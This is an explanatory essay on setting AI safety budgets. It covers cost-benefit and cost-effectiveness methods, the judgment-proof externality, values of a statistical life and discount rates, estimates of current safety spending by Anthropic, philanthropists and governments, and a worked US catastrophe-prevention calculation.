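# How much to spend on AI safety: cost-benefit calculations and benchmarks

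## The decision and the ideas needed to make it

AI safety is work that lowers the chance or severity of harm from AI systems. People who do it test new models for dangerous abilities before release, train them to behave as their makers intend, monitor them once customers are using them, and look for better ways to do all this. The work requires money, staff time and compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI models). Some of the harm is ordinary, such as bad medical advice or help with fraud. The largest sums in the debate concern catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control. There is no market price for a lower probability of catastrophe, so somebody has to decide how much to spend on it.

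Governments and AI developers both face that choice, but they give up different things. A government could otherwise use the money to pay for hospitals or flood defences, or return it to taxpayers. A developer, a company that trains AI models, gives up compute as well as money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a leading developer's compute among safety research, capability research (which makes models more powerful) and serving paying customers, all of which run on the same chips. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in a passage that Gan quotes, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chip time used for safety can't be used to serve customers, and it doesn't improve the next product unless the safety work happens to make the model better.

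### Why a developer and a government reach different answers

Suppose that an AI system could cause a disaster with $3 trillion of damage to property and production, leaving deaths aside for now, and that its developer is worth $300 billion. A $1 billion safety programme would lower the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1.0% to 0.9%. Society's expected saving is the change in probability times the loss, so it is 0.001 × $3 trillion, or $3 billion. The developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected saving is at most 0.001 × $300 billion, or $300 million. A government would therefore buy the programme, but a developer that looked only at its own accounts would not.

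Economists call the missing part an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Here the externality is the $2.7 trillion of damage that the developer could cause but could not pay for. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls this the judgment-proof problem. A firm's liability is effectively limited to what it can pay. Victims bear any losses above that limit, and the firm has no financial reason to prevent them.

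Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, because the firm would pay for the full expected damage every year through its premium. But Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that covering a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

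A developer probably stands to lose even less than its total worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it remains unclear how well existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. If the invented developer expected to escape liability half the time, the programme would be worth $150 million to it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms also set their budgets for verification (checking the work that AI agents do without supervision) by the liability they actually face, so these budgets fall towards the lowest feasible level as that liability approaches zero. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, alongside misinformation and the loss of privacy.

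The people who run AI companies may accept too much extinction risk even though they would die too. Unlike a factory owner whose smoke drifts over another town, they would share in the harm, which gives them a strong reason to prevent it. But AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* argues that most of the cost of extinction would still fall on the other eight billion people. Someone who weighs a private gain against only their own loss will therefore accept more risk than is best for society, even if they strongly prefer survival.

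Some developers have also bound themselves to consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. The purely selfish developer of the example is therefore an exaggeration, at least in Anthropic's case. But the gap remains, because the duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much profit to give up for a given cut in public risk. Competition also discourages caution, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

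Much of the harm from a model built in one country could fall on people in others. A finance ministry that counts only its own residents leaves out that harm, much as a developer leaves out harm to the public. The ministry's estimate of how much to spend should be closer than the developer's to the right amount for the world, but it may still be too low. A government also has to count losses that a developer can ignore, such as those to customers and patients when useful AI services arrive late.

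### Three ways to set a figure

The most ambitious method is cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the costs and benefits of safety spending in money and looks for the budget at which benefits exceed costs by the most. The analyst needs to estimate the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe over a stated period if nothing more is spent on safety, and the effectiveness of spending, which is how much of that risk a given sum removes. The analyst also needs a money value for the harm and a rate for comparing present costs with later benefits. The analysis tends to leave out anything without a price, as well as who pays and who gains. A single result can also hide how uncertain the inputs are. HM Treasury's *New Green Book*, the British finance ministry's guide to judging public projects, keeps ratios of benefits to costs but rules out their use as a "crude pass/fail test".

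Cost-effectiveness analysis does not require putting a monetary value on the result. It measures the cost per unit of result, such as dollars per life saved, and ranks the uses of money by that cost. Suppose that the invented disaster would also kill 10 million people. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points prevents 10,000 deaths in expectation, so the $1 billion programme costs $100,000 per death prevented, which a health minister can compare with the same figure for a vaccination campaign. The analyst still needs to estimate the baseline harm and the effectiveness of the spending, and must measure every benefit in the same unit. A programme that mainly protects democratic institutions, or keeps humans in charge of their own affairs, would look useless if measured in deaths prevented. The ranking also shows only where the next dollar would achieve the most, not whether to spend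 it, so it does not determine how large the total budget should be.

Public bodies often combine cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), an edition since withdrawn, set out both social cost-benefit and social cost-effectiveness approaches. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* describes a US order that encourages agencies to design cost-effective rules and ensure that the benefits justify the costs.

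A decider can also skip the analysis and adopt a benchmark, which may be a spending level or price from another field, or a rule of thumb. For example, a charge on AI could be modeled on a carbon tax, or a developer could set aside a fixed share of its compute for safety. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) opens with a benchmark from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of its national output, through lost economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If the risk from AI is at least as large, spending a similar share may be reasonable.

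A benchmark requires only a figure borrowed from another case and a good reason to think the two cases are alike. It is quick, and outsiders can check whether a government or company has met it. But it repeats any mistake in the original figure, and the United States may have spent too much or too little on Covid-19. It also doesn't show whether money is as effective in the new field as in the old one. Epidemiologists could try to measure how much closing restaurants reduced infections, but no comparable count exists of the catastrophes a safety team has prevented. Benchmarks are more useful for checking whether a cost-benefit calculation gives an absurd result than for replacing the calculation.

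### The next dollar and the average dollar

Whichever method a decider prefers, setting the budget means deciding whether to spend the next dollar. In the earlier example, a programme removes 0.1 percentage points of risk for $1 billion, and the only damage counted here is the $3 trillion to property and production. Suppose a second $1 billion would remove a further 0.02 percentage points.

| Spending | Risk removed (percentage points) | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
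|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 0.10 | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Second $1 billion | 0.02 | $0.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Both together | 0.12 | $3.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Society does better to stop after the first billion, because the second loses $400 million even though the two together return an average of $1.80 per dollar. The total benefit is what all the spending achieves, the average benefit is that total divided by the dollars spent, and the marginal benefit is what one more dollar adds. Whether to keep spending depends only on the marginal benefit, so the rule is to continue until the next dollar avoids exactly one dollar's worth of harm.

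Returns usually fall in this way because a sensible funder starts with the best projects and because skilled researchers are scarce. But they don't have to fall from the first dollar. If a testing laboratory is worth a great deal, but only once it is complete, a funder who stops at the first million dollars that brings a disappointing return will stop too soon.

Ratios mislead for a related reason. A programme that turns $1 million into $10 million of benefits has a ratio of 10 and a net gain of $9 million, while one that turns $1 billion into $3 billion has a ratio of only 3 but a net gain of $2 billion. *Advice on Guidance* (Blomquist 2025), a commentary on draft US rules for benefit-cost analysis, endorses the draft's warning that benefit-cost ratios are not meaningful indicators of net benefits, and its advice to be careful with cost-effectiveness ratios. Cost-effectiveness ratios need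 care because they can change as a programme grows. The $1 billion programme reduces risk at a cost of $10 billion per percentage point, but a second billion would do so at $50 billion per percentage point, so a funder who expected the original price would get only a fifth of the risk reduction they expected from the second billion.

A developer can apply the same rule to compute. More compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research, and moving it makes sense as long as the next unit does more good in safety than in its current use. Because of the externality, a developer and a government will value the same unit differently.

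### Counting lives and years in money

The example has not yet put a dollar value on the 10 million deaths. Analysts do this with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total a group of people would pay for small cuts in risk that are expected to prevent one death among them. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. The EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. People disagree about which figure to use and how well a value based on small risks applies to large ones.

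With a VSL of $10 million, the 10 million deaths come to $100 trillion. The second $1 billion of safety spending removes 0.02 percentage points of risk, so counting the deaths adds 0.0002 × $100 trillion, or $20 billion, to its expected benefit. That spending lost $400 million when the deaths were left out, and it is now well worth making, although the programme is no more effective than before. The externality has grown too. The first $1 billion now saves society about $103 billion in expectation, but it still saves the developer only $300 million, because the developer's losses stop at $300 billion.

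Willingness to pay, the broader idea behind the VSL, is the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in risk. For one person and a small risk, it is the VSL times the change in probability. Jones applies this to a 1% risk of death and gets 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. That is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk, not evidence that any available programme can remove it. A programme that removed half of the risk would justify roughly half of the sum. Willingness to pay also depends on income, which limits what people can pay.

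The remaining idea is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future costs and benefits count for less than present ones. Discounting lets policymakers compare investments across different timeframes, according to CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. This matters for safety spending because the money is spent now and the harm it prevents may be years away. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* recommends 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. At 3.5%, avoiding $1 billion of harm in 20 years is worth $1 billion ÷ 1.035²⁰, or about $503 million, today. Avoiding the same harm in five years is worth about $842 million, so the choice of rate matters much less to someone who expects catastrophe soon than to someone thinking about people not yet born.

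Economists disagree about how to set the discount rate. Some derive it from how much society prefers to have benefits sooner, and others from what the money would earn in its next best use. The Treasury opened a review of its discounting in December 2025, and CETEx urged it to keep using the first approach.

### The order of the steps

A decider who wants to calculate a budget has to start by counting what governments and developers spend now, because the effect of the next dollar depends on how much has already been spent. The next steps are to put a money value on the harm and to estimate how much of the risk more money would remove, which is much harder. From these two estimates, the decider can calculate a budget as a share of national output and compare it with what societies spend on other dangers, with a carbon tax, and with the fixed shares that some people want developers to adopt.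 The decider also has to consider who would give something up, since using compute for safety means either slower progress or fewer services for customers.

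## Counting what is spent on AI safety now

Nobody publishes a total for AI safety spending. Governments and charities release parts of their budgets, but the companies that build the largest models, which probably spend the most on safety, release very little. Anyone deciding how much to spend has to estimate the current total from these partial figures, and the result depends heavily on which work is counted as safety.

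### Which work counts

The usual candidates to count as AI safety spending are testing, alignment research (making models behave as intended), security against model theft, and safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block requests for malware. Much of this also helps the developer's business. A stolen model is a lost trade secret, so a developer would pay for some security even if it didn't care about the public.

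A developer could count some work, such as training on human feedback, as either safety spending or product development. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also turned programs that only continued a text into chatbots that people would pay for.

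Suppose a developer uses $10 billion of compute in a year, $4 billion to serve customers and $6 billion for research. Of the research compute, $300 million goes to work that everyone would call safety and $600 million goes to training on human feedback.

| How the developer books training on human feedback | Safety share of research compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| As capability research | 5% | 3% |
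| As safety | 15% | 9% |

The developer could truthfully report a safety share anywhere from 3% to 15% without reallocating any compute. It could also count only the spending that it would not have made for commercial reasons. If it would have spent $500 million of the $600 million anyway to improve the product, only $100 million counts, and the safety share of all compute is 4%. This measure is closer to what a government wants to know, but it requires guessing what the developer would otherwise have done.

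Some safety costs are lost revenue, which a count of safety spending misses. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7–2.3 billion. Anthropic would lose this revenue if it cut those customers off. But some of them will have broken commercial rules that have nothing to do with safety, so not all of that revenue should count as a safety cost.

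### What Anthropic has disclosed

The best evidence from inside a developer is the registration statement that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public, and amended a week later. Companies can face legal liability for false statements in such filings, so its figures are more reliable than leaks or interviews. However, the accounts for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

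Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. That was about 55% of its operating expenses. Compute and infrastructure was already the company's largest operating expense in the second quarter, at $5.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and it rose to $9.9 billion in the third. Most of the $8.9 billion spent in the first half of the year went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

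Neither Sacra's profile nor Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives a separate amount for safety. That amount can't be calculated from the totals for research and serving customers, either. Alignment experiments presumably fall under research. Filters that check customers' requests run alongside the product, so at least some of their compute probably falls under serving customers.

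Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. That is a judgement about tone, and a company selling shares has an obvious reason to sound like an ordinary business, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of how much the company actually spends on safety.

Anthropic's third-quarter expenses of $17.5 billion include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. If some of those donations go to AI safety charities, the money becomes safety spending when the charities use it. Including it in both Anthropic's spending and a tally of charitable grants would count it twice.

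### Estimates from outside the companies

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, has the most careful outside estimates of how much compute developers use. It based its 2025 estimate for Anthropic on press reports of the company's finances. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI treated as research compute. It also reportedly had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Compute therefore came to $6.8 billion out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

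The share filing provides a rough check on the estimate. It lists $4.4 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, so the estimate implies about $2.4 billion for the last three. That is plausible, because it falls between the average of $1.5 billion a quarter earlier in the year and the roughly $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) instead estimates the number of chips. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divided that power among the types of chip on sale at the time and converted the result to the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. OpenAI put Anthropic's power at about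 three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's.

These estimates are good enough to use as the total when calculating safety's share. They don't show how much goes to safety, because they cover compute for research and for serving customers without separating out safety work. Nobody can work out that amount from the finished models either. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the released model, takes only a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to unpublished experiments, some of which will be safety work.

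Counting people avoids some of these problems, because outsiders can see job titles. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people focused on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. A wider count for 2025, including universities and charities, came to about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked on technical research and 500 on other work such as policy. Both the estimate and the wider count depend on who qualifies, since an engineer who spends a third of the week on misuse filters may count as one safety worker or as none.

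Headcounts also leave out compute, and they are becoming a worse guide to how much research a team can do, because a small safety team with a large allowance of coding agents could do more than a big team without one. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month.

The share of published research classed as safety is easier to collect than other figures, but harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke 2026) used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index by title as safety, capabilities or something else. Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over the years, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

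This count of publications is weak evidence about budgets. Developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate site that the count left out, which may explain part of the fall. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that used a year of staff time and thousands of chips.

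### Governments and philanthropists

Governments' first commitments to AI safety were small. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission planned more than 140 staff for its AI Office, but not all of them work on safety, because the office promotes the use of AI as well as enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose models. These are starting figures, not current budgets, and they indicate only the order of magnitude.

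Philanthropic funding is easier to track. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a charitable funding platform and updated on November 1, lists 13 funders whose giving adds up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information and warns that some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another.

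The figure for the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also depends on what counts as AI safety. The bulletin puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million, which matches the sum of two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Using Coefficient's figure lowers the 2025 total to about $508 million.

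The 2026 total of $1.85 billion is much less certain. Coefficient's expected $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, not only those from AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for another $250 million, but in June it described only about $130 million of grants as close to final, and by November it had not published a list of them. Its programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The other 11 funders together expect to give about $600 million. It is safer to treat the total as an upper figure for these funders.

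Adding together spending by governments, charities and companies also risks double counting. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences, a charitable funder. Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each backer contributed, so an outsider can't divide the money correctly among the government, charity and company totals.

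### The figures side by side

For scale, US national output is a little over $30 trillion a year. The largest cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI data centres and equipment in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, as Epoch AI reports.

| Item | Amount | Disclosed or estimated |
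|---|---|---|
| US national output, one year | about $30 trillion | Official statistics, rounded |
| AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 | nearly $700 billion | Estimated (forecast) |
| OpenAI, compute, 2026 | $50 billion | Disclosed in testimony (forecast) |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion | Disclosed, unaudited |
| Anthropic, research compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Estimated from press reports |
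| Philanthropic funding, 2026 | up to $1.85 billion | Estimated, includes other risks |
| Philanthropic funding, 2025 | $508–566 million | Partly disclosed, partly estimated |
| UK AI Security Institute's predecessor, 2023 | £100 million | Disclosed (starting sum) |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's predecessor, 2024 | up to $10 million | Disclosed (ceiling) |
| Safety staff and research at companies, universities and charities, 2025 | about 1,100 workers | Estimated |
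| Developers' own safety spending | unknown | No comparable figure |

The rows should not be added up. Developers rent much of their compute from the cloud companies, so the same chips can appear once as a cloud company's investment and again as a developer's expense.

The unknown amount in the last row could be larger than all the known safety spending. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, so each 1% of that used for safety is about $400 million. That is more than Coefficient says it committed to AI safety in all of 2025. If Anthropic spends as much on compute in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third, it and OpenAI will together spend about $79 billion on compute in 2026. A safety share of 1% would be $0.8 billion, and a share of 10% would be $7.9 billion.

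Adding the upper figure for philanthropy brings the range to roughly $2.7 billion to $9.8 billion, or 0.009% to 0.033% of US output. This leaves out salaries and spending by other developers and governments, which would raise the total. Spending would have to reach $30 billion to equal 0.1% of US output, and nothing in the available evidence suggests that it is near that. Decision-makers can therefore be fairly confident about the order of magnitude of total spending, even though they know very little about what any single company spends.

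### What a developer would have to disclose

For outsiders to check the share of spending that goes to safety, a developer would need to state its total spending as well as its safety spending. It should give the total for a fixed period and state whether the total includes compute that cloud partners use to sell the developer's models. Anthropic pays for that compute and books the revenue, whereas OpenAI did not fully do either before 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models was equal to at most about 25% of OpenAI's own. Including that much compute in the total would lower a reported safety share from 5% to 4%.

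The developer would also have to report its total compute in both chip-hours and dollars. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute bill on short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. If they cost twice as much per chip-hour, and $500 million of safety work ran entirely on chips under multi-year contracts, safety would account for 5.1% of compute spending but 6.8% of chip-hours.

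A figure for safety spending should come with a list of the projects it covers and the compute and staff time for each. Work that also improves the product, such as training on human feedback, should have its own line, so that readers can include it or leave it out. Staff time should be given in full-time equivalents rather than job titles, and the list should also include the compute that AI agents use on safety research.

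An independent reviewer would then have to compare the list with the company's records of which jobs ran on which chips, because it is hard to tell a project's purpose from its name. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic intends to host outside evaluators inside the company even if its rivals do not. Those evaluators could do the comparison if their terms gave them access to the job records and the right to publish their findings.

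## Putting a money value on the harm avoided

Most of the harm in a catastrophe is death, so the money value of preventing a catastrophe depends on which value of a statistical life (VSL) the analyst uses, whose lives count, how steeply later benefits are discounted, and whether people not yet born count. Governments have guidance on most of these choices for roads and air-quality rules, and the US guidance has changed considerably since 2025.

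### Which VSL

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) takes the midpoint from a review of studies, $9.0 million in 2013, and adjusts it for inflation and real earnings. The Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012.

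British road-safety appraisals use much less, a little over £2 million per death prevented in recent years, or roughly a fifth of the American figures. Lower incomes explain only part of the gap. US agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers get for risky jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people in surveys, as Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

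US agencies don't all have to use the same value for a statistical life. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House guide to analysing regulations, is in force again. It cites academic estimates from $1 million to $10 million but doesn't prescribe one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.

An agency can also decline to use a VSL. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone (GBH, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). The agency said its earlier analyses had often given the public "false precision and confidence" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method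 of valuing health risks, told Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

The EPA's reasoning would rule out any calculation for AI, because scientists have measured soot's effect on death rates far better than safety research's effect on the risk of catastrophe. But an analyst who leaves out a benefit in effect values it at zero, which is no more precise than a wide range.

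Agencies have also disagreed about how age should affect the value of a life. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2024 VSL guidance valued the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure (PolicyRisk, *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*), but the commission withdrew it in February 2026. Another approach is to value years of life. HHS divides its VSL by the discounted years that a 40-year-old can expect to live, which gives $611,000 a year at a 3% discount rate. Valuing years instead of lives makes a large difference for air pollution, which mostly kills old people, but little difference for a catastrophe that kills people of all ages. The average American has about 44 years left on Shulman and Thornley's figures, which is close to HHS's figure of 40.7 years for a 40-year-old.

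### Whose lives

A national government normally counts only harm to its own residents. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US analysis done this way leaves out about 96% of the deaths in a worldwide catastrophe. In 2023 the Biden administration revised Circular A-4 and gave agencies more freedom to count effects on people abroad. The Trump administration rescinded that version in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) argues that the nine peer reviewers mostly thought the 2023 rules on scope and discounting ill-advised.

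An analyst who counts foreigners has to decide what dollar value to put on their lives. VSL estimates depend on income, so *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) tells analysts to examine separately who gains and who pays. If everyone is valued at the US VSL, preventing a worldwide catastrophe is worth about 25 times the benefit to Americans alone. If each country's VSL is proportional to its income, the multiple is only about four, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output.

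Scaling by income makes sense when poor countries pay for their own safety, since they may prefer to spend the money on clean water. It is harder to defend when a rich country pays, because nobody in the poor country has to give anything up.

### Which discount rate

Under the restored Circular A-4, agencies use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, instead of the uniform 2% in the 2023 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The 7% rate reflects what private investment would have earned, and the 3% rate reflects how people trade present against future consumption. The National Law Review reported that the 2023 version also let the rate fall for distant effects, to 1.1% by 2164.

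These rules cover regulations, such as an order that developers test their models. A separate guide, Circular A-94, covers spending, including grants for safety research. In April 2025 the White House budget director revoked its 2023 edition and reinstated the 1992 one (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The 1992 edition's main discount rate is 7%.

Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported on September 4 that Britain's Treasury, by contrast, would lower its discount rate. The University of York (2026) gives the change as 3.5% to 3%. It followed an independent review, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), which also recommended a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance", meaning projects that bring the most benefit when society is in severe trouble, such as pandemic preparedness. A department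 would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualified for the 1.5% rate.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | $100 of harm avoided in 10 years is worth | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US guidance now in force | $51 | $3 |
| 3% | US guidance now in force, for regulations | $74 | $23 |
| 3%, then 2.5% after 30 years | UK review, standard projects | $74 | $25 |
| 2% | US guidance of 2023, rescinded | $82 | $37 |
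| 1.5%, then 1% after 30 years | UK review, social insurance | $86 | $52 |

The present values calculated with these discount rates differ by less than a factor of two over ten years, which is small compared with the disagreements about risk. The difference grows to a factor of about 15 over 50 years.

The British rate comes mainly from the Ramsey rule, which in its basic form sets the rate at δ + μg. Here δ is how much society prefers earlier benefits just because they are earlier, g is the growth of consumption per person, and μ is how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The Treasury's old figures were 0.5% + 1 × 2%, plus 1% for catastrophic and other risks, which made 3.5%. Freeman and Groom use 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% and subtract 0.5% for the possibility of rare economic disasters. That gives 1.875%, which they round to 2% after checking it against other evidence. They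 then add 1% because most public projects pay off best in good times.

The old 1% partly represented the chance that a catastrophe would wipe out a project's benefits. An analyst who also entered a separate baseline risk in an AI calculation would therefore have counted the same danger twice.

Preventing an AI catastrophe looks like social insurance, since it averts an extreme loss. But AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe might first make people much richer, which would raise the discount rate. If consumption grew by 10% a year, Freeman and Groom's formula would give a rate of 12.5% before any premium for risk. A VSL that rose with incomes would offset most of that discounting. Discounting lives at 7% while holding the VSL constant, as Shulman and Thornley do in their cautious case, therefore understates the value of lives saved later.

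### A worked calculation for the United States

Shulman and Thornley combine these choices in a cost-benefit analysis of a ten-year US package against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population is below 9 billion, so if everyone faces the same risk, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in one. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

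| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | about 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at DOT's lowest VSL for 2021 | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
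| Benefit minus cost | $646 billion − $400 billion | $246 billion |

Most of these choices make the package look less worthwhile. The VSL is the bottom of DOT's range, 7% is the highest official rate, and the calculation assumes the government pays the full cost at the start and gets no benefit for ten years. It also leaves out foreigners and smaller disasters. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive in 2025, so $517 billion of the benefit remains even if later generations are excluded.

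In the cautious case, an official British-style VSL of about $2.7 million would cut the discounted benefit to roughly $249 billion, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the risk removed. They put the benefit-cost ratio in that case at over 5, and the inputs in the table give about 8. With DOT's main 2021 VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate as well, the benefit comes to $8.05 trillion and the ratio to just over 20. Under British rules, even a ratio that high could not be used to rank the package above a hospital programme, because HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) restricts such ratios to comparing different ways of meeting the same objective.

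The result depends on how much risk the package removes, and the evidence for that figure is thin. Shulman and Thornley claim a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points, meaning that across a large set of worlds like ours, weighted by the evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This illustration explains the figure but doesn't show that the package would achieve it. They estimate the total risk over the decade at about 1.85%, so the package would remove about a twentieth of it in the cautious case and more than a quarter in their preferred case. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.062 percentage points.

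AI is a very small part of the package. The itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of that is for biological threats, including $122 billion for a network to detect new pathogens in water. Nuclear measures and AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion each. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the risk reduction comes from the AI work. The whole package could still pass a cost-benefit test because of the pandemic measures, even if the AI work achieved nothing. If the AI work achieved most of the reduction, the right AI budget could be far above $10 billion.

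The result therefore doesn't set a budget for AI safety. $10 billion over a decade is $1 billion a year, and the philanthropic funders in Manifund's list already expect to give up to $1.85 billion in 2026, though some of that is for other risks. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risk from AI, so they were considering earlier opportunities, which were cheaper than those a funder would find now.

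For AI, the calculation is more useful for finding how much risk the spending must remove to be worthwhile. On the cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety spending pays for itself if it removes about 0.0015 percentage points of risk, or 1.5 chances in 100,000. A sceptic has to argue that the spending would reduce risk by less than that, which could happen if it funds work that developers would have done anyway.

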